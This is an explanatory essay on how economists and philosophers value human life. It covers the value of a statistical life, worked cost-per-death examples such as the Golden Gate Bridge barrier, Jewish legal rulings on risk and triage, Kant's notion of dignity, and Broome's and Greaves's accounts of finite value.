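# Is a human life infinitely valuable? Finite values, small risks and public policy

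## What it means to put a value on a life

In economics and moral philosophy, the value of life is the question of how much weight a decision should give to preventing a death when prevention uses up money, time or other things people want. Governments face this question whenever they set a speed limit, approve a medicine or decide how clean the air must be, because nearly every such rule could be stricter, and a stricter rule would usually save lives. Since the late 1960s, economists have had a standard way to put a number on this, called the value of a statistical life (VSL). Philosophers and legal scholars still dispute what the number means and whether decisions should use it.

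A road barrier is a simple case. Until January 2015, only a row of yellow plastic tubes separated opposing traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The bridge district had counted 128 head-on collisions and 16 deaths since 1970, according to Claims Journal (2015). The district then installed a $30 million movable wall of steel-clad concrete blocks, which virtually eliminated the possibility of head-on collisions, according to the Golden Gate Bridge Highway and Transportation District's *Moveable Median Barrier*.

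Sixteen deaths in 45 years is about one every three years. If the wall lasts 30 years and deaths would otherwise have continued at that rate, it prevents about eleven deaths, at roughly $2.8 million each. If lives were the only thing at stake, a board that bought the wall would be treating the prevention of a death as worth at least $2.8 million, and a board that saw the same figures and kept the plastic tubes would be treating it as worth less, even if neither board mentioned the value of a life or thought it had one in mind.

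In practice the inference is rougher. The wall prevents injuries as well as deaths, and the district had reasons besides money for its long hesitation. The district's *Project Timeline* records that the board rejected a two-foot-wide barrier in 1985 as not feasible. In 1997 a traffic engineer from Northwestern University told the board that the choice about a narrower model was "a virtual toss-up". Later consultants warned that narrower lanes might reduce the bridge's capacity. So a refusal shows only that the lives saved and the wall's other benefits did not persuade the board to accept its cost and other drawbacks.

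Buying a safety measure implies that a life is worth at least the cost per death prevented, and refusing it implies that a life is worth no more than that. Between 2002 and 2006 Missouri put 179 miles of cable barrier along its freeway medians, and deaths from vehicles crossing the median fell from a peak of 24 a year to 2, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Cable Median Barriers in Combination With Rumble Strips* (2017). Installation cost $60,000 to $100,000 a mile, according to the Transportation Research Board, plus $6,000 to $10,000 a mile each year for upkeep. Using the peak year would overstate the cable's effect, so a fairer baseline is the average for 1999 to 2003, about 20 deaths a year. On that baseline, ten years of cable cost between $120,000 and $200,000 for each death prevented. Someone who would pay up to $1 million to prevent a death would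 have bought the cable, and so would someone who thinks no sum too great, though the two would disagree about the bridge.

### Expected deaths, statistical lives and known people

The eleven deaths in the bridge sum are expected deaths. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Here it is the average number of deaths over everything that might happen, and the actual toll can differ a good deal. The last fatal head-on crash on the bridge happened in 2001, according to ABC7 News' *Golden Gate Bridge will get new dividing barrier*, so a concrete wall would have prevented no deaths of this kind for a dozen years afterwards. Audacy's *Golden Gate Bridge Has Become Safer For Drivers* reported no head-on crashes or deaths in the five years after installation. This is weak evidence that the wall prevented deaths, since there had been no fatal head-on crashes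 for years before it. The underlying rate may also have dropped well before 2015. At one death a decade, the wall would prevent three deaths in 30 years, at $10 million each.

Economists adopted this way of counting after an attempt to leave lives out. In 1950, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank working for the US Air Force, finished a study of how best to bomb the Soviet Union. According to *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013), they left out the lives of aircrews because they saw no way to quantify them, which had the same effect as valuing them at zero. Their plan was to fill the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, and it infuriated Air Force commanders, many of whom were former pilots.

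The economist Thomas Schelling offered a way round the difficulty in a 1968 essay by considering small changes in risk instead of whole lives, as earlier writers had done. He wrote that his subject was "not a particular death, but a statistical death" (quoted in Hammitt and Treich (2007), *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*). A statistical life is one expected death made up of small risks spread over many people. Banzhaf gives the example of a city of one million where cleaner air cuts each resident's risk of early death by 1 in 500,000. The city can expect two fewer early deaths, though few residents would notice the change in their own risk.

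An identified life, by contrast, belongs to a particular known person who will die or be saved. In Econlib's retelling of Schelling's example, a community will spend millions to rescue a trapped miner but won't buy a $200,000 guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. Hammitt and Treich treat the difference between identified and statistical lives as a matter of degree, which depends on how much anyone knows about who bears the risk. Grace Dammann, a doctor, was one of many drivers on the Golden Gate Bridge who each had a very small chance of a head-on collision, until a crash in 2008 paralysed her. When she then asked the district for a barrier, she was an identified victim.

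The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, discusses a further case, the anonymous life, in which someone is certain to die but nobody can tell who. In one group of a million people, each person runs an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. In another group of a million, exactly one unidentified person will die. Each individual faces the same odds in both groups, but the number of deaths in the first can vary (the chance of none is about 37%), while in the second it is always one. Wolff doubts that the distinction matters much for policy where the statistics are steady. Around 3,500 people a year died on Britain's roads at the time, and anyone could predict the next year's total fairly closely without knowing who would die. Rare disasters are harder to judge by their average toll. A nuclear accident that happens once in 100,000 years and kills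 100,000 people comes to one expected death a year, but Wolff thinks it far from obvious that regulators should treat it like a series of separate accidents that kill one person a year.

Analysts sometimes measure risks this small in micromorts, a unit that the decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed in 1984 for valuing risks. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 is ten micromorts. A million micromorts, spread over any number of people, add up to one statistical life.

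### The basic sum

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the arithmetic to the public in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a risk of 1 in 100,000 of dying in the coming year, and that on average they would pay $100 to be rid of it. Removing the risk averts one expected death, and the group as a whole would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer:

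VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

That is also $10 a micromort. The calculation uses only the average payment, so some of the 100,000 people may offer $20 and others $400. Economists infer such payments from wages, purchases and surveys, and the resulting values are high in rich countries. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services put the value at about $13.4 million for 2024.

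The VSL is used in cost-benefit analysis, which judges a policy by adding up its gains and losses on one scale, usually money. With a VSL of $10 million, and counting only deaths, a $30 million barrier passes if it averts more than three expected deaths. The bridge's record since 1970 suggests it would avert eleven, so it passes comfortably. At one death a decade it would only break even, so the result depends as much on the forecast of deaths as on the value of a life. Passing means, as EPA explains, that the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose. They may not actually do so, and the total does not show who gains and who loses.

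Each person in the EPA's example has put a value of $100 on a very small risk, which is different from agreeing to die for $10 million. The value people put on a risk need not rise in proportion to its size. Wolff imagines a game of Russian roulette, played for money, with a gun of two million chambers. Most people would play for a modest sum, perhaps a pound. With two chambers the risk is a million times as great, but someone who accepted the pound can rationally refuse a million pounds. Wolff assumes that many people would refuse any sum.

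A simple model in Hammitt and Treich makes the point exact. Take a person who is otherwise sure to survive the year, has wealth *w*, and wants as much expected wealth as possible but has no use for money after death. The required compensation for a probability *x* of dying, meaning the smallest sum that leaves this person no worse off, is

C = *xw* ÷ (1 − *x*)

Setting *w* at $10 million reproduces the EPA's $100 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. For an even chance of death, the formula gives $10 million, compared with $5 million under simple scaling. A 99% chance requires $990 million, and no finite sum is enough for certain death. The VSL is the slope of this curve where the risk is small. A person can therefore put a finite value on small risks and still refuse every offer for a certain death.

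The figure also doesn't measure what a person is worth. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in a passage that Wolff quotes, warns readers not to confuse it with the value that society or the courts might put on a real person's life. An older method came close to measuring a person's worth by counting the earnings lost when someone died, and it could give a retired person a value below zero. A VSL doesn't imply this, because a pensioner with no earnings may still pay for a smoke alarm. *What is your life worth?* (Broome, 2008) asks how good it is for a person to go on living, and rejects both "everything" and "nothing" as answers. How much that person would pay to reduce a small risk is a different quantity, which depends partly on income.

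The term "value of a statistical life" can cause the confusion, and there have been attempts to replace it. The EPA has proposed "value of mortality risk", because the usual term suggests a mugger demanding "your money or your life". The economist Trudy Ann Cameron, whom Banzhaf cites, wanted to "euthanize" the phrase and speak of people's willingness to swap money for "microrisks". But the old term remains in use, including by Pega and colleagues.

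### Three separate questions

Arguments about the VSL often run together three questions that have independent answers.

Saying that lives are equal means that a death counts the same whoever dies. It doesn't determine how much each life is worth, since two lives can be equal at $1 million each, at $10 billion each or if both are infinitely valuable. The EPA recommends one central figure for everybody, whatever their age or income, so each death counts the same in the calculation. That would still be true if the figure were ten times as large.

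People can ask whether other goods ever outweigh a life, or a risk to one, without mentioning money. In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. According to figures that Dye presents in the lecture *What is a human life worth?*, drivers in the states that did so saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. Anyone who wonders whether that was a good exchange is already weighing lives against time. Valuing the hours at the average wage expresses the same exchange in dollars, at $1.54 million per death.

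Someone may accept that trade-offs are unavoidable and still object to expressing them in money, perhaps because rich people can offer more for safety than poor people can, or because a price on survival seems demeaning. Dye points out that the common unit need not be money, since a health service can compare treatments by how much health each one produces from the same budget. Whether to use dollars is also a separate question from whether lives are equal. Someone can consistently believe that lives are equal and weigh them against other goods while rejecting dollars as the measure, or accept dollars while denying that lives are equal.

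There are three views in this debate. The first holds that every human life is infinitely valuable, so no saving of money, time or convenience can justify leaving people exposed to a preventable risk of death. The second holds that all lives are equally valuable but their value is finite, so a large enough gain in other goods can justify a small enough risk. The third rejects both infinite value and putting a price on life, and holds that governments should decide how much to protect people based on what they owe them.

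## The case that every life is infinitely valuable

The most explicit argument for infinite value comes from Jewish medical ethics, a field named after a 1959 book by Immanuel Jakobovits, later Britain's Chief Rabbi. In *Medicine and Judaism*, Jakobovits writes that Jewish law regards every human life as "absolute and infinite in value". If a whole life is infinitely valuable, its last hour is too, because "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", as Tendler and Rosner (1993) write in *Quality and Sanctity of Life in the Talmud and the Midrash*. Multiplying infinity also leaves it infinite, so a million lives are worth no more than one.

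Jakobovits argued that if human life were not infinitely valuable, its worth would depend on life expectancy, health or usefulness to society. If a patient with an hour to live had almost no claim to life because an hour is worth so little, a patient with two hours left would have twice that claim, and a patient with a year left several thousand times as much. Hardly any two people would have lives of equal worth. Jakobovits saw no defensible line between calling individual patients "worthless" and the Nazi killing of people whom the regime considered inferior.

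This is a good argument against measuring a person's worth by the time they have left. It doesn't show that the worth must be infinite, since lives can also be equal at a finite value. But if the value is finite, we can still ask whether half a life should count for half as much. That question is settled if the value is infinite, because every part of a life is then worth as much as the whole.

Jewish law on killing fits the argument closely. The twelfth-century codifier Maimonides ruled that killing a patient who is moments from death is as much a capital crime as killing a healthy person. Jakobovits also cites a Talmudic case about a child falling from a high roof. Anyone who kills the child in mid-air is in principle guilty of murder, even though the child would have died moments later.

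Numbers make no difference either. If captors threaten to kill a hundred hostages unless the group hands over one of its members for execution, the group must refuse. Jakobovits explains this by saying that one life and a hundred lives have the same infinite value. That alone can't justify the refusal, because if the values are equal, neither choice is worse, so neither is forbidden. Equal value would also give a rescuer no reason to save a hundred people rather than one, which is one of the formal problems with infinite value. The prohibition on handing someone over rests on the ban on killing, and on the Talmud's challenge to anyone who would kill to survive: how do you know that your blood is redder than his?

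### Equality at the bedside

In the spring of 2020, hospitals had to plan for a shortage of ventilators for COVID-19 patients. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues recommended using the machines to do the most good, which might mean favouring younger patients with fewer other illnesses, and even taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Nevins (2020) objected in *Triage and the Sanctity of Life*, a ruling that the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved with no votes against. He held that doctors may not take a ventilator from a patient because someone else is younger, healthier, likely to live longer or more useful to society. Doing so, he argued, would undermine the belief that "life has infinite worth".

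The practical worry was about disabled and old people. Nevins quotes the disability scholar Ari Ne'eman, who accepted that discriminating against patients who need more resources might save more lives, but pointed out that fewer of the survivors would be disabled. Rabbi Elliot Dorff, a colleague on the committee, disagreed with Nevins and argued that saving more people more completely fulfils the duty to save life.

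This kind of equality can lead to more deaths. *Aging and the aged in Jewish law*, edited by Walter Jacob and Moshe Zemer, discusses the Talmud's story of two travellers in a desert, one of whom has just enough water for one person to reach safety. The sage Ben Petura held that they must share it, although both will die. Rabbi Akiva held that the owner's own life comes first. Neither sage asked which traveller was younger or more useful. Nevins similarly gives great weight to who already has the ventilator.

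As an exception, however, he allows doctors to move a ventilator from a patient they expect to die within a year to one who can recover. This is hard to reconcile with Jakobovits's point about the last hour, because if both patients' remaining time is infinitely valuable, the prospect of recovery shouldn't count for more. Nevins justifies this by saying that treatment is less effective for a dying patient. But that is a judgement about how much life the ventilator can save, and infinite value was supposed to rule out such comparisons.

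A much older rule raises the same difficulty. *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature* (Bleich, 2003) explains that the Talmud lets a dying patient risk the little time left on a treatment that may either cure or kill. It cites the biblical story of four starving lepers who walked into an enemy camp because they would certainly die where they were. Later rabbis disagreed about the odds required. Ze'ev Wolf Leiter allowed the gamble with one chance of success in a thousand, while Joseph Hochgelehrnter wanted at least an even chance. *Risky Treatments* (Steinberg, 2015) gives the usual modern condition, that the patient would otherwise die within twelve months. All of these rulings assume that a patient may reasonably prefer a chance of years to the certainty of days. If the days and the years were both worth infinity, the patient would gain nothing by gambling. So the "part of infinity"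 argument works better as a reason never to kill or neglect people with little time left than as a measure of what that time is worth.

Defenders of infinite value also don't think that doctors must prolong every life at any cost, although Linzer (2013), in *Treatment of Terminally Ill Patients According to Jewish Law*, describes a widespread belief that Jewish law requires this. Tendler and Rosner distinguish prolonging life, which is a religious duty, from prolonging dying, which is not. They also accept the traditional rule that a Jew must die sooner than commit murder, idolatry or certain sexual offences. Hendel (2025), in *The Life Process*, describes a girl born with severe deformities. One doctor thought an operation had a slight chance of prolonging her life, but Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach told her parents not to go ahead. Hendel explains the ruling by the special legal status of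 newborns who are not expected to survive. Steinberg calls the value of life supreme but "not absolute", so he would reject the part of Jakobovits's phrase that calls it absolute.

### Kant on price and dignity

People who argue on secular grounds that life is infinitely valuable often appeal to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant divided things of worth into those with a price and those with a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, as insurance money can replace a stolen car. Something with a dignity is above all price and has no equivalent, and Kant held that humanity has dignity insofar as it is capable of morality.

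Thomas Hill, in *Humanity as an End in Itself* (1980), takes Kant's "above all price" to mean that nobody may trade away one person's dignity for any amount of money, or to honour the dignity of two people, or a thousand. On this reading, dignity can't be added up across people, and it makes little sense to ask how large it is. Dignity would be an infinite quantity only if the phrase meant "worth more than any sum". Oliver Sensen, in *Kant on Human Dignity* (2011), goes further and argues that Kant used "dignity" to mean an elevated standing, not a kind of value.

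The non-quantitative readings seem closer to the text, because Kant defined dignity by the lack of an equivalent and never by size. They also lead to different conclusions about safety. An infinite quantity would swamp every cost in a calculation. A status that forbids people to buy and sell one another, or to use one another merely as tools, doesn't settle how much a city should spend on crash barriers. (Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a bar of this sort in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners.)

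Kant also didn't think that staying alive outranked everything else. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), a ruler threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person, and Kant holds that the man ought to refuse. Kant was less sure about small risks. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he asked whether a person may accept smallpox inoculation, which endangers life in order to preserve it, and left the question unanswered. The rabbi Israel Lipschitz, whom Bleich cites, put the danger of inoculation at one in a thousand and allowed it because the danger from the disease was greater.

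### Cuomo and the pandemic

The best-known political statement of this view came from Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, in defence of the state's COVID-19 shutdown. Grossman (2020), in *Value Judgment*, quotes him saying in March 2020 that "if everything we do saves just one life, I'll be happy." In May, when the question was how fast to reopen, Cuomo said that a faster reopening would lower the economic cost but raise the human cost. He added that nobody was openly discussing how much a life is worth, and that his own answer was "a human life is priceless. Period."

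Economists and libertarians did not take the March position seriously. Jacob Sullum called it irrational in *Reason* magazine, because government agencies routinely and properly weigh the cost of rules that might save lives. The economist Colin Camerer pointed out that nobody can reduce risk to zero and that money, staff and ventilators are all limited.

Cuomo's words can be read more sympathetically as a demand for candour. An official under pressure to reopen has an incentive to talk about jobs and leave out the deaths, especially when many of the dead will be old or already ill. Insisting that life is priceless forces those deaths back into the discussion, which is reasonable. But a governor who took the claim literally could never decide when to reopen, because every possible date carries some additional risk of death. In a *Times of Israel* blog post, Feldman considers a religious version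 of the argument, that saving life overrides everything and so the economy must stay shut even if it collapses. Feldman rejects it, first because everything people do involves some risk.

### Sea voyages, dangerous work and childbirth

Jakobovits faced this problem too. He wrote that any risk to life, however remote, suspends nearly all religious laws. Yet in the same essay he allows cosmetic surgery with minimal danger if it will help someone earn a decent living or keep a marriage happy. If a fraction of infinity is still infinity, even a minimal chance of death ought to outweigh those benefits.

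Rabbis had faced the puzzle much earlier because of the rule that people who return safely from a sea voyage or a desert crossing must give thanks. If these journeys are dangerous enough to call for thanks, it is unclear why anyone is allowed to make them. One authority whom Grossman cites concluded that people may never knowingly do dangerous things, and that the thanks are for surviving unexpected dangers on the way. Most authorities looked for a principle that would permit such journeys.

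Their answers weaken the infinite claim to different degrees. One test is to keep the danger the same and change the reason for taking the risk. If the ruling changes, they are weighing something else against life, and the infinite claim has a limit. Otherwise, the principle only determines which dangers count.

The oldest principle permits risks that people customarily accept. The Talmud allows certain risks because "many have trodden" there, and quotes a psalm that God preserves the simple. By this rule parents could have a son circumcised on a cloudy day, which the sages thought more dangerous than a clear one. In Bleich's modern example, a patient can't use the risk of a taxi crash as a reason to refuse to see a doctor. Even a considerable danger can be permitted if enough people accept it. According to *Rabbis Condemn Smoking*, Rabbi Moshe Feinstein urged people not to smoke but would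 not declare it forbidden, partly for this reason.

Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Shomer Peta'im Hashem (1)* distinguishes two ways of understanding the rule. Common acceptance of a risk may mean that, legally, there is no danger, in which case the claim that life is infinitely valuable stands but doesn't apply. Or the danger may remain and the law may permit it anyway, which would be a real concession. Bleich mostly takes the first view, placing such risks below the threshold of "danger". But he also finds it inconceivable that the law would deny people ordinary activities such as crossing the street, which sounds more like the second.

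The nineteenth-century German rabbi Jacob Ettlinger gave a more precise answer in his collection of rulings, *Binyan Tzion*. He held that when danger is already present, the slightest chance of saving a life overrides other laws. Rescuers must dig through a collapsed building on the Sabbath even if they will probably find nobody alive. If the danger lies only in the future, the ordinary legal rule of following the majority applies, so a person may go ahead if most people who do so come to no harm. A traveller may therefore board a ship, because he is not yet in danger and most ships arrive. Ettlinger defended pregnancy on the same grounds, even for women it might endanger, because intercourse itself is safe and usually no harm follows.

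Ettlinger's answer passes the test, since it makes no difference why the traveller is sailing. It limits when the claim of infinite value applies without changing the value of life itself. But taken literally, it would allow a voyage that kills one passenger in ten and forbid one that kills six in ten, although an infinite loss should rule out both. It also depends heavily on the distinction between present and future danger. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Conduct on Weekdays as a Standard for Pikuach Nefesh* describes a later dispute in which Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg drew a similar distinction for breaking the Sabbath and Auerbach rejected it.

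The *Divrei Malkiel*, another collection of rulings that Grossman summarises, permits people to break religious law to protect themselves from a remote possibility of danger, but doesn't require them to. Those who keep the law and run the risk are not guilty of something like suicide. Here too, the purpose makes no difference. The ruling turns a duty into a permission without lowering the value of life. But it treats a small probability as different in kind from a large one, and the arithmetic of infinity doesn't justify that distinction.

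The *Shem Aryeh* permits a risk to life when the activity is both "the custom of the world" and "a matter of necessity". This covers business travel, childbirth and even a war that a ruler chooses to fight, but not tourism. Under the ruling, people should avoid a voyage to see the world even if the danger is "low and very remote". A merchant and a tourist on the same ship have the same chance of drowning, yet the ruling permits only the merchant to sail. The difference must come from the value of the trade. The ruling therefore limits the claim that life is infinitely valuable, because it lets commerce outweigh a risk to life.

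Many other rulings separate livelihood from recreation in the same way. Ezekiel Landau, the eighteenth-century rabbi of Prague, forbade hunting for sport, partly because a hunter goes among packs of wild animals. But he allowed a poor man to hunt for a living, comparing him to merchants who cross the sea (translated in Sefaria's *How Much Are We Required to Give Up to Save Lives?*). The Talmud had already given wages as the reason a labourer risks death by climbing a high ramp or hanging from a tree. Some rabbis disagreed. Grossman cites one who forbade workers to take jobs they knew were hazardous and forbade employers to offer them.

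A defender of infinite value could reply that a livelihood is a matter of life and death. This is true for a family close to starvation, which must weigh the risk of hunting against the risk of starving. The Talmud compares poverty to death, and says that robbing someone of even a small coin is like taking their life. But a medieval commentary in the Sefaria collection restricts the remark about robbery to people who might go hungry, and notes that many are not so poor. The reply also doesn't apply to a prosperous merchant who could stay at home and eat well, yet the *Shem Aryeh* lets him sail.

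All this concerns people deciding for themselves or their families, but public authorities are in a different position. Mann (2023) discusses whether police should drive on the Sabbath to calls that are very unlikely to involve a threat to life. The chance of a death on any single call is tiny, but a policy of staying away would apply at every station every week and would very probably lead to a death eventually. Mann therefore counts all the future cases together and concludes that the duty to save life will often apply.

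By the same reasoning, a transport ministry can't treat road deaths as remote or rely on most drivers arriving safely, because across a whole country some deaths are close to certain. Custom may still excuse ordinary traffic, since Bleich holds that people may impose commonly accepted risks on others as well as on themselves. But it does little to excuse a new chemical or a higher speed limit, because nobody is used to those risks yet. To permit them, a government would need something like the merchant's exemption, and would have to decide which benefits are necessary enough to justify the deaths.

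## The case that lives are equal in value and finite

Lives can be equal in value without being infinitely valuable, just as two people can be the same height without being infinitely tall. Unlike an infinite value, a finite one makes two deaths twice as bad as one, so a rescuer has a reason to save the larger group. It also lets a government weigh life against health, freedom and the relief of suffering. For example, a health service might be able to use the same money either to prevent one death or to end severe chronic pain for a group of patients. If the life is infinitely valuable, the service must prevent the death however many patients are in pain. If its value is finite, the right choice depends on how bad the pain is and how many people have it.

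The philosophers Andrew Bailey and Joshua Rasmussen argue that equality is evidence for infinite value. Durham and Pruss summarize Bailey and Rasmussen's two arguments in *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?* The first is that any particular finite value, whether 10 points or 10 million, would be arbitrary, so it would be surprising if everyone shared it. The second is that if everyone has the same finite value for their own sake, and usefulness adds to it, then more useful people are worth more overall, such as a lung specialist during a respiratory pandemic. Adding usefulness to an infinite value doesn't change it, so everyone stays equal.

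Neither argument is a strong objection. The number of points is arbitrary only in the way that the choice between feet and metres is, and what matters is how a life compares with other goods. A supporter of finite value can also accept that the specialist is more useful, because the claim is only that people are equally valuable for their own sake.

Durham and Pruss object that if people are infinitely valuable and there is only one size of infinity, a nuclear war that left a single survivor would destroy none of the value that people have for their own sake. They avoid this result by using infinities of different sizes. They still think that people may be infinitely valuable, but people's overall values are then no longer exactly equal.

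### From lost earnings to small risks

If the value of a life is finite, someone has to estimate it. According to Greaves (2014), *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, the usual method until the 1970s was to count lost output. The "gross output" version set the cost of a death at the person's expected future earnings, and the "net output" version subtracted what the person would have consumed. Both measured what other people lost and ignored the victim's own interest in living. Greaves quotes a 2003 Asian Development Bank report that still recommended gross output for developing countries because, it argued, the aim of increasing national wealth suited their needs.

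Another approach was to look at what officials were already willing to spend. Banzhaf describes how Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, tried this in a 1963 dissertation under Schelling. The US Air Force had expected to pay $80 million to design an ejection capsule for its B-58 bomber. Carlson allowed for overruns and upkeep, assumed the capsule would save one to three lives a year, and concluded that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at a minimum of between $1.17 million and $9 million. The Air Force's instructions on when to eject from a plane with faulty controls implied a minimum of only $270,000. Carlson thought one reason for the high values was that many senior commanders had been pilots and identified with the crews.

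Carlson also noticed that pilots accepted the extra danger of flying for about $2,280 more in pay. He treated that figure as the price of a risk and didn't convert it into a value per life. Banzhaf divides it by the added risk of death and gets between $491,000 and $983,000 per life.

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), Schelling made this step the basis for judging public spending. He argued that the value of a lower probability of death is what it is worth to the people who may die. He accepted that economists can't put an objective value on avoiding death, but said the same would be true of cola if nobody sold it, at least until they asked people. Economists could therefore estimate the value of safety from prices or surveys. Banzhaf reports that the first published comments on the essay were dismissive and complained that it lacked a rigorous analysis of risk.

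In Carlson's main calculations, a pilot's life was worth whatever the generals would pay to save it. Schelling proposed giving the pilot a say in the figure.

### Two ways to ground a finite value

The usual defence of the VSL follows Schelling. People accept some small risks for money and pay to avoid others, and studies of wages and safety purchases try to estimate the rate at which they trade money for risk. A government that uses the same rate treats people's safety roughly as they treat it themselves, and it doesn't need a theory of what makes life good.

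In *How to value a person's life* (2022), his Brocher Lecture, Broome suggests that the value of a life depends on the person's wellbeing at each time, and that the natural default is to add up these amounts. Someone who dies at 40 but would otherwise have had 40 more good years loses the wellbeing of those years. Broome doesn't insist on simple addition, since a life that gets steadily better may be preferable to one with the same total wellbeing that gets steadily worse. Health economists use a narrower version of this measure called the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in worse health as less.

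This account gives equal weight to equally good years, whoever lives them, so saving a 30-year-old usually does more good than saving an 80-year-old. Chappell, in *Against "Saving Lives"*, argues that moral equality means considering everyone's interests fully and fairly, and that a longer extension of life is a greater benefit. *The contested value of life* describes the philosopher John Harris's view that all valued lives count equally, whatever their age or quality.

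Jakobovits would have seen Broome's version as the danger he warned about, because it gives patients a weaker claim the less time they have left. Broome answers that doing the most good isn't the only consideration. A scarce treatment may do more good for patients who are otherwise healthy, but he thinks it would be unfair to refuse it to people because their lives are already worse. This protects sicker patients through a separate principle of fairness rather than through the value of their lives.

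Another worry about adding up wellbeing is that it might make people replaceable. In *The value of living longer*, Broome compares two tiny countries, each of which always has two equally well-off inhabitants. People in one country live twice as long as people in the other. At any moment the two countries look identical, and over time they contain the same total wellbeing. Broome still thinks the country with longer lives is better, so a new person with the same wellbeing doesn't make up for someone's death.

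### Why payments and wellbeing can disagree

Broome holds that the badness of a risk is the badness of the outcome multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is one ten-thousandth as bad as death. Exposing 10,000 similar people to that risk is therefore as bad as exposing one person to certain death.

Required compensation doesn't follow this rule because it rises faster than the risk. Each row of this table represents one expected death, and the compensation figures come from the earlier model of a person with $10 million and no use for money after death.

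| People exposed | Risk to each | Compensation for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about $1,000 | about $10 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | $1.11 million | $11.1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 1 | certain | no finite sum | no finite sum |

Leaving fairness aside, Broome considers all four rows equally bad. Adding up compensation, however, makes the third row twice as bad as the first and the last row infinitely bad. Broome concludes that money is a poor measure here, which he compares to a measuring rod that keeps changing length, because its value to the person falls as death becomes more likely.

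He also thinks this is why economists turned to statistical lives. Adding up compensation for actual deaths would rule out any dam or bridge whose construction kills a worker, and pricing small risks avoided that result. Banzhaf's history supports this only in part. Economists recognised that nobody would sell their own life, but the analysts at RAND, and Carlson after them, were looking for finite values in officials' decisions and had no infinite figure to avoid.

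The disagreement in the table hardly matters for most safety rules. The exact total in the first row is only about $1,000 more than $10 million, and few regulations involve risks near 1 in 10. Broome's other objections to adding up willingness to pay matter more in practice.

One problem with adding up what people would pay for safety is that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. People in poor countries offer less because they need the money for other things, so an unadjusted sum gives their lives lower priority. Adding up payments can also produce contradictions. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the sum can favour moving from one situation to another and also favour moving back. A stricter test requires the sum to favour the same option in both directions, but Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that it can still rank A above B, B above C and C above A.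 The usual justification for the method is that the winners could compensate the losers, but a positive total doesn't guarantee this, because making the payments would change prices.

These are good reasons not to treat the total as a measure of social good, but the payments are still useful, and Broome himself wants to keep them as evidence. Greaves explains that analysts could weight each payment by how much money matters to the person. The infinite sum for certain death would then cause no trouble, because money is worth nothing to someone who is dead and has no concern for what happens to it. But inferring the value of a life from payments for small risks would require people to treat probabilities consistently, and they often don't.

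Broome proposes asking people what they would pay for a little more life of a particular kind. Suppose a person in a rich country would pay $40,000 for another year of a certain kind of life, and a person in a poor country would pay $1,000 for a year of the same kind. Broome assumes from the start that the year is equally good for both, so the poorer person's dollar counts forty times as much. This method requires analysts to find kinds of life that rich and poor people could both lead, or at least a chain of overlapping comparisons between them. As a substitute, Broome gives a QALY the same value for everyone, which he admits is a rough approximation but thinks is much better than treating all dollars as equal.

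### What a death costs other people

Both approaches mainly ask what life is worth to the person who has it. Greaves points out that a public decision should count everyone's gains and losses. A death causes grief and disrupts a family's plans. It deprives others of the work the person would have done, and frees the food, space and other resources the person would have used. It may also make other people more afraid. Each effect may be small for any one person, but together they could be about as large as the victim's own loss.

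Greaves's main argument concerns overpopulation. Suppose that, apart from the effects on others, adding a person to the world is good by exactly as much as that person's life is good for them. Suppose too that the world's population is at its best size, so an average additional person makes the world neither better nor worse. Then the good that average people get from their own lives must equal the net burden they place on everyone else. When such a person dies early, their loss and the relief to others cancel out. What remains is the harm from the change itself, such as bereavement and broken plans, which is probably much smaller than the usual figures for the value of a life. If the world is overpopulated, the effects on others count for even more. If the population is well below its best size, the victim's own loss may still be the main harm.

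The argument is valid for an average whole life, but a death removes only the later part of a life. Greaves notes that a fifteen-year-old has used a lot of resources and hasn't yet had time to make up for them through work. A young adult's remaining years may therefore benefit other people on balance, even if a whole average life doesn't. Greaves doesn't offer a replacement figure. Many people also reject the assumption that creating a happy person is good in itself. Someone who rejects it can hold that the world has too many people and still think preventing a death is worth a very large amount of money.

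Counting effects on others also threatens equality in a way that Broome's account doesn't. A parent of small children would count for more than someone with no family, and a productive worker for more than an unemployed person. A government could use one average figure for everybody, but its reason would be fairness or convenience, because the effects of a death on other people do vary.

### Can enough headaches outweigh a life?

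If a life has finite value and curing a headache has some value, then curing enough headaches seems to be worth more than saving a life. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, accepts this disturbing consequence and argues that it is hard to avoid.

His argument moves in small steps. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. A larger number of somewhat lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and mild sprains to mild headaches. If each group of harms is worse than the one before it, and "worse than" carries over from step to step, then some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

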